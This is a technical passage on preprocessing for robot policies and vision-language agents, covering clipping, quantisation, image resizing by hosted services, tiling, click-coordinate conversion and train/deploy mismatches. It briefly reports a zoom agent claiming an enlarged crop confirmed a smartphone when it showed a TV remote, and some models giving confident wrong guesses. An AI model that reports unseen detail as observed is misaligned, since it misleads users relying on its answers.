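The hand in the robot arm's list may be near the gripper for only 0.3 seconds. If the policy needs two images to tell whether the hand is approaching, they can be at most 0.15 seconds apart. Keeping every fourth frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second is enough, since the images are then 0.13 seconds apart. If the policy received only every tenth frame, it would miss the hand completely in 10% of cases. With an image only every 0.4 seconds, as in OpenVLA-OFT, it would miss the hand in 25%. The robot also needs time to compute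 an action and stop the arm after it receives the images.

### How much history to keep

A longer stack of frames can't lower the best possible score, but it can make learning harder. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained almost 200 robot policies to measure this in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. A diffusion policy learns by imitation and produces actions by refining random numbers in steps.

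On a simple lifting task, histories of up to 20 observations did no harm. On two harder tasks that don't need a long memory, longer histories lowered success when the policies learned from half the usual number of demonstrations, but the drop shrank with more demonstrations. Another task required memory because the robot had to push a block to the centre and later return it to the side it came from. With half the usual data, policies with long histories still did worse than policies with short ones, mostly because they failed at pushing. Those that managed the pushing usually chose the correct side. With the usual amount of data or twice as much, the policies with long histories did better.

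Network design also mattered, and one common design failed badly with long histories. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this may explain why earlier researchers considered long histories so fragile. When data were scarce, training each policy on a mixture of short and long histories made it succeed 1.25 to 2 times as often as the group's best ordinary method, depending on the task.

Shortening the history given to a finished policy measures how much that policy relies on history, rather than how much the task needs. *WorldToken* (2026) tested 50 policies trained with ten steps of history, and all 50 did worse when given only one or two. With one step they averaged 27.9% success, while policies trained with one step from the start averaged 47.2%. Much of the drop therefore came from the policies' reliance on history. The greyscale tests of SmolVLA showed the same difference between what a policy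 relies on and what the task needs.

A policy's history can cover a long period with fewer frames if it includes only a few important moments. *BPP* (2026) uses a vision-language model to pick frames that show the answers to simple questions about the task's progress, and passes only those to the policy as its history. Mhammedi and Cohan apply the same idea when they add a fifth frame in Montezuma's Revenge. But the selection is itself preprocessing, and any moment it leaves out is missing from the policy's input.

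### Why pipelines rescale and clip numbers

A pipeline often standardises a numeric reading x and then clips the result:

z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation, clipped to the range −c to c

Suppose a distance sensor has a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m in the training data, and c is 5. A distance of 4.5 m gives z = 5, so every greater distance is also clipped to 5. This may not matter for a slow robot, but a vehicle that travels at 4 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 5.3 m to stop. When its input first shows an obstacle getting closer, the vehicle is already too close to brake in time.

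Rescaling nevertheless has a good justification. Consider the simplest possible network, which multiplies its input x by one weight and reduces the squared error in steps of size α. Each training step on the same example multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αx². For a pressure of 120, α must stay below about 0.00014, or the error grows instead of shrinking. For a distance of 0.2 m, a step size of 0.0001 would need about 170,000 steps to halve the error. One step size can't suit both readings unless the pipeline first brings them to similar sizes. (Optimisers that adapt the step for each weight, such as Adam, reduce this problem.)

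Clipping protects training from rare extreme values. If a faulty sensor produces z = 50 and the learning rate α is 0.001, one training step flips the sign of that example's error and makes it 1.5 times as large. With the input clipped at 5, the same step reduces the error by 2.5%.

Experimental support for clipping observations is less direct. Hafner scaled pixels to the range 0–1 and reduced rewards to −1, 0 or 1 so that training settings would be more likely to carry over between tasks. He found it essential to clip the gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, because his networks otherwise diverged early in training. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards so that they could use one learning rate for all their games, and acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Neither study compared training with and without limits on the observations.

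### Setting limits that keep the needed distinctions

Clipping limits calculated from the training data can be in the wrong place, because the most important readings may be rare. Suppose a robot arm has to open a valve when the pressure rises above 130, and the normal pressure is 120. If the recordings contain few emergencies and the standard deviation is 1.5, clipping at 5 standard deviations turns every reading above 127.5 into 127.5. The policy then can't distinguish a harmless 128 from a dangerous 135. Clipping at the 1st and 99th percentiles has a similar effect on any emergency that makes up less than 1% of the data.

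Clipping is especially risky for sensors that barely change during training. Suppose a motor's temperature averages 20°C in training, with a standard deviation of 0.01°C. If the normalized value is clipped at 5, every temperature above 20.05°C looks the same, so the policy can't tell a slightly warm motor from an overheating one.

The builder can avoid this by basing the limits on the list of distinctions the policy needs to make and on the sensor's physical range. For the pressure, z = (x − 120) ÷ 20 with a clip at 4 covers readings from 40 to 200. The best action changes at 130, which becomes 0.5, and normal variation of 1.5 becomes 0.075. If a reading has to cover a very wide range, the builder can add a second input that is 1 when the pressure exceeds 130 and 0 otherwise. The scale and limits have to stay the same in deployment.

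Rounding can erase the difference between two values even when both are well inside the clipping limits. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, so a depth range of 10 m is divided into steps of about 39 mm (10,000 mm ÷ 255). If a camera looks straight down at a floor 2.01 m away, the top of a 20 mm ledge is 1.99 m away. Both distances round to level 51, so the ledge disappears from the image. If the camera moves 10 mm closer, the floor stays at level 51 but the ledge rounds to level 50, so it appears about 39 mm high.

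The table compares the step sizes of four ways to store depth:

| Storage | Step at 0.5 m | Step at 2 m | Step at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, 0 to 10 m | 39 mm | 39 mm | 39 mm |
| 8 bits, 0 to 5.1 m | 20 mm | 20 mm | Clipped |
| 8 bits, 1 ÷ distance, 0.5 to 10 m | 1.9 mm | 30 mm | 745 mm |
| 16 bits, 0 to 10 m | 0.15 mm | 0.15 mm | 0.15 mm |

With steps of 20 mm, the ledge always changes the stored value by at least one level, though a policy needs a larger change if the sensor is noisy. Storing 1 ÷ distance suits a gripper that needs precision close up, but a robot that has to detect the same ledge from across a room would miss it. Using 16 bits preserves both the close-up precision and the distant ledge, but takes twice the memory.

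A high success rate doesn't prove that the clipping limits are safe, because the policy may not use the clipped numbers. The same limits could then fail in a policy that depends on them. When Cui and colleagues added errors of up to 50 mm to the hand position that the arm reported, two of their policies performed exactly as before, and the code for those two never passed the position to the network. Most of the others barely reacted, but success fell by about 20 percentage points for X-VLA, which bases its movements on the reported position.

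## When a hosted model's service resizes the image

Many agents send photographs or screenshots to a vision-language model hosted by another company. After the builder has chosen the colour, size and frame rate, the hosting service may shrink the image again or reject it before it reaches the model. If the service shrinks the image, the model receives φ_service(φ(o)), and the builder writes only φ. A service can shrink images without the builder noticing, and in *RoboTeam*, shrinking them halved the number of tasks that agents completed.

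Suppose an agent has to report the colour of a car that is 20 pixels wide in a drone photo of 8000 by 6000 pixels. If the agent sends the photo to a recent version of Claude, Anthropic's model, the service shrinks it to 2212 by 1659 pixels. The car is then 5.5 pixels wide and has about a thirteenth of its original pixels. If the agent sends the same photo to one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models at the default setting, it gets an error message. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives this example and rounds the car's reduced width up to 6 pixels.

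### The rules in autumn 2026

Most services cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into one visual token, the unit in which the model processes the picture and the customer pays for it. A cap on tokens is therefore also a cap on pixels. The table applies each rule to the drone photo:

| Model and setting | Limit | Photo arrives as | Car's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens of 28 × 28 pixels | 2212 × 1659 | 5.5 pixels |
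| Earlier Claude models | 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1,568 tokens | 1270 × 952 | 3.2 pixels |
| Gemini, default | 1,120 tokens | About 2,300 to 2,600 pixels wide | About 6 pixels |
| Gemini, ultra high | 2,240 tokens | About 3,100 to 3,400 pixels wide | About 8 pixels |
| GPT-6 models, default | Error above 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels | Error | None |
| GPT-6 models, high | 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 | 4.6 pixels |
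| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,384 tokens of 32 × 32 pixels | About 4730 × 3550 | About 12 pixels |

The limits for Claude match those in *Vision*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. The token limit usually decides the final size. The long-side limit alone would give 2,576 pixels and a car 6.4 pixels wide. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes code that computes the exact size, and it gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568 pixels, but the scan needs 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 for the earlier models.

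Google's *Media resolution* lists Gemini's token caps but no sizes in pixels. Vohra and Xu estimated the widths in the table from the smallest text that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read, and warn that the estimates may be too large.

OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide documents the GPT-6 rule for the largest model, Astra. Vohra and Xu measured two models the guide omits, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found the same limits. The drone photo needs 250 × 188 = 47,000 patches, far above 30,000.

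Because Qwen3.8-27B is an open model, its image size limit can depend on who hosts it. Qwen's model card gives no limit for still images, so a builder has to check the image processor's settings or ask the host. The host that Vohra and Xu used allows 16,384 tokens, or 16.8 million pixels. This is close to the 16 million pixels that Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* gives for most of the Qwen models Alibaba hosts.

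These rules differ between models and sometimes change for the same model. By default, GPT-5.5 shrinks a large image to 10,000 patches, so the car would be about 9 pixels wide. An agent that switches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra gets an error for the same photo. In OpenAI's guide, the limit for GPT-5.4 mini at the "high" setting was 1,536 patches in June 2026 and 2,500 in October, so an agent's input can change even when nobody has edited its code.

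### The smallest text that survives

The builder needs to know both the image size that reaches the model and how many pixels the model requires. Vohra and Xu measured this requirement using images of random five-character codes, each printed in black on a white label against a plain grey background. A thick red ring marked the label so that the difficulty was in reading the code, not finding it. They used ten text sizes, with capital letters from 4 to 128 pixels high, and four background sizes. Each model received 20 codes for every combination, or 800 images per setting.

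The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which a model read half of the codes exactly:

| Model and setting | 1024 × 768 | 2048 × 1536 | 4096 × 3072 | 8000 × 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
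| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Error |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Gemini's default gives an image the same number of tokens as "high". Every model here except Qwen reads letters 5 pixels tall at least about half the time on the smallest background, but these models need letters about three times as tall on the largest background.

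Vohra and Xu also sent the two Claude models images that they had shrunk by the older, stricter rule, which allows a direct check on whether shrinking is responsible. On the two largest backgrounds, the newer rule keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so if shrinking is responsible, the smallest readable letters should be 1.74 times as high under the older rule. On the largest background, the ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the second-largest, it was only about 1.55 for both.

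Qwen's host passes on the three smaller backgrounds without shrinking them, yet the letters still had to grow from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels to stay readable. Resizing can't explain that increase, so something about a large image makes small text harder to read even when the model receives every pixel.

For an 8K photo (7680 by 4320 pixels), the fitted curves predict that a model at its default setting reads half of the codes when the letters are 10 to 13 pixels high. OpenAI's default setting rejects a photo this large because it needs 32,400 patches. The 10 to 13 pixel estimate is optimistic for most real tasks, since they require reading more than half of the text correctly and real text is rarely black on white with a red ring around it.

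### Tiles and zooming on real photos

Vohra and Xu then asked 601 multiple-choice questions from three public benchmarks about small details in large photos. They sent each photo unaltered, as tiles, and through a two-step zoom. For the tiles, they cut the original into four or nine overlapping pieces and sent them with a small overview of the whole photo. For the zoom, the model received the photo and named the region it needed, then a second call sent that region, cut from the original, with the overview.

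| Model | Photo as is | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

Tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for Claude and Gemini. The two-step zoom did about as well with roughly 40% of the image tokens. Raising Gemini's setting to ultra high added only 5.5 points for Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Flash.

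OpenAI's large gains come mainly from avoiding rejected photos. Under the default setting, the service rejected the photo for 215 of the 601 questions, and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. Sol scored 79.0% on the photos that the service accepted.

An agent would save tokens if it could tell in advance which photos need tiles. Vohra and Xu tried, without success, to predict this with a check that uses the image size, the service's rule and the results of the printed-code test to estimate whether a detail 16 pixels high would still be readable. With this check, the photo was sent untiled for at least 96% of the questions for Claude and Gemini, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiling everything. Lowering the detail size to 8 pixels recovered about half of the accuracy gain from tiling for Claude, with about half of the tokens.

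The printed codes did justify the check, because 16-pixel letters are just about readable even on an 8K photo. But recognising an object or its colour is evidently harder than reading a letter of the same height. On V\*Bench, one of the benchmarks, the typical target was 36 pixels across its shorter side, and tiles still raised Claude's and Gemini's accuracy by 8 to 18 points.

### Why tiles help when the photo already fits

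Shrinking explains only part of the gain from tiles. For 304 of the 601 questions, Claude's service passed the photo to the model at full size, and tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. For the other 297, where the service shrank the photo, tiles added 16.8 and 17.2 points. Questions with full-size photos account for about two fifths of Haiku's total gain and a quarter of Sonnet's. Vohra and Xu believe tiles help with full-size photos because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo.

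Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, split this explanation into two causes. An object may cover too few visual tokens, or a single call may ask the model to search and report too much. They measure the first as

S = m × s ÷ t

where m is the object's size in the original image, s is the scale at which the image arrives and t is the side of a token in pixels. For the car on Claude, S = 20 × 0.2765 ÷ 28, or about 0.2 of a token. They call the amount of searching and reporting L, and use the number of targets in an image as a rough measure of it.

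Shi and colleagues tested the idea in about 187,000 requests to 12 models, which had to find every copy of a given object in drawings, floor plans and photographs. Models missed more objects when each object covered few tokens. The S at which a model found half of the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28, so they recommend 1.5 to be safe, which is 42 pixels on Claude and 48 on GPT and Qwen models. A 36-pixel target has an S of only 1.3 on Claude even at full size, which may be why tiles helped on V\*Bench although the 16-pixel check indicated that they weren't needed.

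The number of tiles sent in each call also affects how many symbols a model finds, even when the scale stays the same. GPT-5.6 found 77% of the symbols on 14 large architectural drawings when it received the tiles in separate calls, but 47% when Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of the same scale into each call.

Splitting can also do harm. Shi and colleagues prove that it can't lower the expected share of objects found if these conditions hold:

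- No tile shows the objects at a smaller scale than the whole image would.
- Neighbouring tiles overlap by at least the size of one object, so that every object appears whole somewhere.
- The model is monotone, which means that it doesn't find fewer objects when they cover more tokens or when there is less else in the image.

A common method breaks the rule about scale by resizing every drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cutting it into 1,024-pixel tiles. This enlarges the symbols on a large drawing, but on a small one it shrank them from 2.86 tokens to 1.40, and GPT-5.4 found only 75% of them instead of all. Cutting an image into four tiles without overlap left 9% to 19% of the targets split across a boundary.

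A builder can guarantee the first two conditions by arithmetic, but the third depends on the model. The third condition held for every image that Shi and colleagues had resized to fit the services' limits, but it failed for some larger images sent to OpenAI models. In GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode, F1, a score that combines missed objects with false finds, fell from 0.89 to 0.33 even though each symbol had more tokens. The proof covers only tasks in which each object has its own answer. To tell whether a car is left of a bus at the far end of the street, the model must compare two tiles, so it also needs the overview.

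Full protection is expensive. Covering an image so that every object gets S tokens per side takes at least

tokens = (image area ÷ m²) × S²

At S = 1.5, the 20-pixel car requires 48,000,000 ÷ 400 × 2.25, or 270,000 tokens, compared with 4,740 for the photo sent whole. At Anthropic's price of $4 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per photo rises from 2 cents to $1.08. Nine tiles would cost less, but the car would be about 16 pixels wide on Claude, which is three times as wide as before but still only 0.6 of a token's width.

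### Answers about detail that never arrived

When a photo loses the detail needed to answer a question, a model may respond that it can't tell, or it may guess. Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that a model answered correctly from tiles but incorrectly from the whole photo. In most of these cases, the whole photo had probably lost that detail, though some answers would have changed by chance. Each question included the option that the image didn't show enough detail, and each model gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

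| Model | Could not tell | Wrong with confidence of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 43% |

Claude's remaining answers were wrong guesses with low confidence, while Gemini gave all of its wrong guesses with high confidence. On the printed codes, by contrast, models almost never claimed to have read text that was far too small. Vohra and Xu suspect that multiple-choice questions encourage guessing because one option always looks plausible.

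Claude's reply is therefore a useful signal of whether to send tiles. An agent that first sends the photo as it is, and sends tiles only if the reply is unsure, scored 72.4% with Haiku and 82.9% with Sonnet. Both scores are within 1.4 points of always using tiles, and the agent used 62% to 70% of the tokens. With Gemini, the same approach scored 2.7 to 3.7 points below always using tiles. All the models ran at a low reasoning level and answered each question once. If an agent's prompt never offers "not enough detail" as an answer, the models may well guess more often.

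A zoom tool doesn't always stop a model from guessing. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited a 45-megapixel street photo to make three versions, in which a woman held up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. The released agent DeepEyes answered "smartphone" for all three. With the remote, it zoomed in on the right spot and still wrote that the enlarged image confirmed a smartphone. When given only that crop in a new conversation, it recognised a TV remote. The input contained the detail and the network could represent it, but the agent had answered based on what people usually hold up in the street.

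Ordinary training can't remove this habit, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct reading. Lin and colleagues trained their own agent with extra reward for answering correctly on the full set of versions of a photo. It solved 63.3% of the sets in full, a modest gain over the 59.3% solved by an agent with standard training, which rewards each image separately.

### Screenshots and clicks

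Agents that operate a computer lose text in the same way. Resizing a screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks a letter 12 pixels high to 8 pixels for a recent Claude model and to about 4.6 pixels for an earlier one. The smaller size is close to the point where the models in the printed-code test read only half of the codes. For computer use, Google recommends its ultra high setting, and OpenAI recommends "original", which keeps the image at full size unless it exceeds the limits.

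These agents also have to click, and Anthropic explains that Claude returns positions in the pixels of the image after resizing. For an earlier Claude model, the service shrinks a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 to 1456 by 819, and then pads the bottom to a height of 840 to fill the last row of patches. Suppose the centre of a button is at (1600, 900) on the screen, and the model locates it perfectly and returns (1213, 683). Where the click lands depends on how the agent's code converts that answer:

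| Conversion | Click lands at | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1213, 683) | 387 pixels left, 217 up |
| Assumes a resized image of 1568 × 882 | (1485, 836) | 115 left, 64 up |
| Scales by the padded height of 840 | (1600, 878) | 22 up |
| Scales by 1456 × 819 | (1600, 901) | 1 down |

The padding mistake is the hardest to notice because the error is zero at the top of the screen and grows towards the bottom, so clicks on a menu bar would work while clicks on the taskbar would miss. On a high-density display, where one logical pixel covers several physical ones, the code also has to divide by the display's scale factor.

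It is safest to shrink the screenshot in the agent's code before sending it, because the developer then knows the exact size and can choose the resampling method. Anthropic's computer-use and browser-use tools require this, since they return an error for a screenshot above the model's limits. For other images, a setting called "oversized_image" makes the service return an error instead of shrinking the picture. Long sessions can also reach a stricter size limit, which applies to every image once a request holds more than 20, including old screenshots. Anthropic advises keeping both sides of each image within 3,000 pixels in that case. An agent that sends full 4K screenshots as ordinary images could work for 20 steps and fail on the next.

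Resizing can also reveal content that is invisible at full size, so anyone checking what an agent received should look at the resized image.

### Deciding how to send an image

1. Find the current rule for the exact model, detail setting and host. Repeat this whenever any of them changes.

2. Compute the size that arrives, and multiply the detail's size by the same factor. Anthropic publishes code for this and OpenAI a calculator. Then send a trial image and compare the token count that the service reports with the predicted one. In the tests by Vohra and Xu, the two matched for every printed-code image that the services accepted.

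3. Send the image as it is if the smallest important detail still covers about 1.5 tokens per side and the image isn't crowded. For a less costly mistake, an agent using Claude can send the whole image first and look closer only after an unsure reply.

4. If the detail is too small and the agent knows where it is, cut that region from the original and send it with an overview. Enlarging the crop gives the object more tokens.

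5. If the agent doesn't know where to look, use the two-step zoom when the surroundings are recognisable in the overview, and overlapping tiles when they aren't or when the task is to find every object. Vohra and Xu recommend the two-step zoom for every photo sent to Gemini, since its confident replies hide lost details.

6. Convert any returned positions back to the original image, including the offset of the crop or tile they came from.

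In the overview of the drone photo, the car is hard to make out, but the right corner of the car park may be easier to find. If the agent can narrow the search to a region of 900 by 675 pixels and enlarge it 2.1 times, the car will be 42 pixels wide in the image Claude receives. The crop uses about 3,500 tokens, fewer than the whole photo, in which the car was 5.5 pixels wide after resizing.

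## Keeping preprocessing the same in training and deployment

Image preprocessing can differ between training and deployment even when a builder runs the policy on their own hardware, with no hosting service to resize the images. Training often runs on a server, while the finished policy runs on a small computer inside the robot with different software. Someone then has to reimplement the preprocessing or use another library whose steps have the same names but may give different results. The policy then receives φ_deploy(o), although it was trained only on φ_train(o).

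Training does not determine what the network does with inputs that φ_train never produces. The network often works on inputs close to familiar ones, but closeness depends on the pixel values rather than on how the picture looks. Each filter in DQN's first layer adds up 256 weighted inputs (8 by 8 pixels in four frames). Suppose the weights are equally large and every input is off by one grey level, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The sum then changes as much as if one pixel in one frame had gone from black to white, though no person would notice a difference of one level. Random errors mostly cancel in such a sum, but a different resizing rule makes the same error at every similar edge, so its errors can add up.

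### One name, several transformations

The phrase "84 by 84 greyscale" can describe several different transformations. *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roibu, 2019) converts Atari frames to grey, crops them and shrinks them to 84 by 84 with nearest-neighbour resampling. Mhammedi and Cohan used bilinear resampling for the same size, and Lanczos resampling for a simulated maze. On an uncropped frame, a white line one pixel high in row 99 vanishes with nearest-neighbour resampling but becomes grey, with a value of 64, with plain bilinear resampling.

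Two libraries can resize the same image differently even when both use a method with the same name. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) shrank a 6 by 6 test pattern to 3 by 3 with the nearest-neighbour method of two common image libraries. Pillow returned a completely black image and OpenCV a completely white one, because they round positions differently. On an Atari frame, one rounding rule starts by copying rows 1, 3, 6 and 8, while another starts with rows 0, 2, 5 and 7, and the two have no rows in common anywhere on the screen.

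The two libraries' bilinear methods differ too, since Pillow smooths an image before shrinking it and OpenCV doesn't.

### What the usual mismatches do to the input

The table uses the robot arm's lamp and pressure sensor. Normalisation subtracts 120 from the pressure, divides by 20 and clips at 4, so the policy should open the valve when the normalised input exceeds 0.5.

| Mismatch | What the policy receives | Effect on information |
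|---|---|---|
| Another resampling rule | Thin objects brighter, dimmer or missing | Partly lost |
| Red and blue swapped | The red lamp as (0, 0, 255) | Shifted |
| Values left at 0–255 instead of 0–1 | Every number 255 times too large | Shifted |
| Centre crop missing | Everything smaller, with an unfamiliar border | Shifted |
| Stronger image compression | Blurred colours and false edges | Lost |
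| Mean pressure recomputed as 128 | A pressure of 135 as 0.35 instead of 0.75 | Shifted |
| Statistics not loaded (mean 0, deviation 1) | Every pressure above 4 as 4 | Lost |

Channel swaps are common because OpenCV stores blue first and most other libraries store red first. In a colour picture, a person would notice that the red lamp had turned blue. After greyscale conversion, the swap is much harder to notice because it only makes the shades slightly wrong. The red lamp, for example, has a value of 29 instead of 76. Scaling errors can also be invisible, because many image viewers stretch any range of pixel values to fit the display.

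With the recomputed mean, the valve stays shut until the pressure reaches 138. The code runs without an error, and 128 may be an accurate average for the new site, but the policy requires the old mean.

A crop changes the apparent size and position of objects. Suppose a robot arm must place parts within 3 mm, and its policy is trained on random crops that each cover 90% of the image's area. At deployment, the policy should receive a central crop of the same area, which keeps about 95% of each side. If the deployment code omits the crop, an object 250 mm from the centre of the view appears where one at 237 mm should be, an error of about 13 mm.

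Compression removes detail before resizing. Some video hardware delivers images in the NV12 format, which uses 12 bits per pixel instead of 24. It keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only one colour value for each block of four, so a single red pixel shares its colour with three neighbours.

### Measured effects on image classifiers

The best early measurements come from image classification. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) examined a mismatch that most researchers introduced on purpose. During training, the standard code cuts out a random region covering between 8% and 100% of a photo and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. During testing, it shrinks the whole photo and takes the central 224 by 224 square. The inputs are the same size, but the same object appears on average 0.80 times as large in testing as in training.

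They took ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained it at 224 pixels and tested it at other sizes:

| Test size in pixels | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 320 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 76.6% |

Testing at 288 pixels enlarges objects by a factor of 1.29, which roughly cancels the factor of 0.80. At 448 pixels the network scores lower than at 224, even though it receives the most detail, so lost information can't explain the drop. The larger image changes the typical values inside the network, and its last layers were trained on the old ones. When Touvron and colleagues retrained only the last layers on images of the new size, the values again closely resembled those from the original training.

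*SysNoise* (2023) measured how accidental preprocessing mismatches affect more than 20 networks by training each with one set of software and testing it with others. Changing the resizing method lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 1.7 percentage points, and changing the decoder, the program that turns a compressed file into pixels, lowered it by about 1 point. Accuracy fell more in small networks. Resizing alone lowered the accuracy of MCUNet, which is designed for chips with 320 kilobytes of memory, by up to 9.3 points. This matters for robots because their onboard computers often need small networks.

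A mismatch doesn't always lower the score. Wang and colleagues say they trained their networks with Pillow's bilinear method, but their ResNet-50 scored 77.4% with that method and 78.0% with OpenCV's. A good result in deployment therefore doesn't show that the training and deployment pipelines match.

### Lost and shifted information

Information is shifted if some function g converts the deployment input back into the training input, so that φ_train(o) = g(φ_deploy(o)) for every observation. For example, g swaps the channels back if they were swapped, or divides by 255 if scaling was missing. The builder can add g to the deployment code or retrain the policy on the new inputs, and in principle neither lowers the best attainable score.

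φ_deploy loses information if it gives the same output for situations that φ_train kept apart. Retraining can't undo a harmful collision of this kind, but fixing the deployment code can, provided the code still receives the original observation. If the camera itself compresses the image too strongly, the builder has to change the camera's settings.

Many mismatches do both, and retraining shows how much of each there is. *SysNoise* trained ResNet-50 separately with several resizing methods and tested every version with all of them:

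| Training method | Test: Pillow bilinear | Test: Pillow nearest | Test: OpenCV bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8% | 75.3% | 76.7% |
| Random mix of methods | 76.2% | 75.9% | 76.4% |

Switching from Pillow's bilinear method to its nearest-neighbour method after training lowered performance by 4.4 points. Training a network with nearest-neighbour from the start recovered 3.8 of those points, so most of the drop came from the mismatch between training and deployment. The remaining 0.6 may come from lost detail or ordinary variation between training runs. Retraining with OpenCV's bilinear method recovered the whole drop caused by switching to it.

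SmolVLA's failure on grey images also came mostly from the mismatch between training and deployment images, since the version trained with random colours succeeded about as often in grey as in colour. In Starpilot, by contrast, agents that Trumpp and colleagues trained on small images from the start still did worse, which suggests that the small images lacked detail the agents needed.

Resizing may still harm a policy, even though the remaining effect in the *SysNoise* table is small. The main object in a typical test photo is large enough to stay recognizable under any of these methods, but a signal lamp a few pixels wide might disappear, and its loss would hardly change an average over thousands of photos.

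### Measured effects on robot policies

Open robot policies provide newer evidence, because anyone who downloads one has to rebuild the input it was trained on. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, built shared test software for such policies and tried to reproduce published scores. *Visible Touch* (2026) reports a smaller test of image orientation, with five attempts per setting on one LIBERO task. The table shows what single mismatches did:

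| Policy and benchmark | Mismatch | Success when matched | Success with mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Centre crop left out | 76.2% | About 3 points lower |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | Hand rotation in another angle range | 97% | 83% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Long | Hand rotation in another angle range | 95% | 56% |
| X-VLA, LIBERO | Robot's position read from the wrong source | 97.8% | 42% |
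| GR00T, SimplerEnv | Hand position missing | 30–55% | 0% |
| Stanford miniVLA, LIBERO | Image rotated by 180° instead of flipped vertically | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

OpenVLA's crop appears in its evaluation code but not in its paper. A three-point loss is modest, but it is as large as many of the improvements researchers report.

The change in the picture looks small compared with its effect on the miniVLA result. An image rotated by 180° and the same image flipped vertically are left–right mirror images of each other, and a mirrored table with a few objects on it still looks ordinary. But the policy must send the arm to the correct side. Five attempts are few, but the policy went from succeeding every time to never succeeding.

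The rotation error shows that a policy can fail badly even when its input loses no information. A turn of 200° one way gives the same orientation as a turn of 160° the other way. One convention writes it as 3.49 radians and the other as −2.79. A line of code converts between them, but training on the first convention does not teach a network that −2.79 is the same orientation. The drop is probably larger on LIBERO-Long because its tasks are longer, which gives the policy more chances to fail.

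Choi and colleagues found these faults only by comparing intermediate values with those of the original code, step by step. Even then they didn't find everything. After their repairs, GR00T reached 59.7% on SimplerEnv's Google Robot tasks, still 8 points below its published score. The code that runs after the network needs the same checks, because success falls to 0% if it treats a target position as a movement or the reverse.

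### One module, saved with the policy

The simplest protection is to write φ once, as a module that both the training code and the deployment code import. The module and the libraries it calls need version numbers, because an update can change what a resizing method does without changing the method's name.

The file that holds the network's weights should also hold the preprocessing module's version, the image size, crop, orientation, channel order and value range, and the normalisation statistics. The crop setting needs a unit, since 0.9 could mean 90% of the area or 90% of each side. If any of these is missing, the deployment program should stop with an error at startup rather than silently use defaults such as a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

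If the robot's hardware can't run the training module, the builder has to port it to other software, test the port, and retrain if the two can't be made to match. Training on a random mix of resizing methods is a reasonable compromise when one policy has to run on many kinds of hardware. In the *SysNoise* table, the mix lowered accuracy by 0.4 points with Pillow's bilinear method but kept accuracy within about half a point across all three tests. More general fixes did worse. When the decoder changed, ResNet-50 lost 1 point of accuracy without adaptation and 4.8 points when it was adapted during testing without labels.

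### A worked reference-frame check

A reference frame is a stored raw observation paired with the training pipeline's output for it. Before each release, the builder runs the deployment pipeline on the same raw observation and compares the two outputs number by number.

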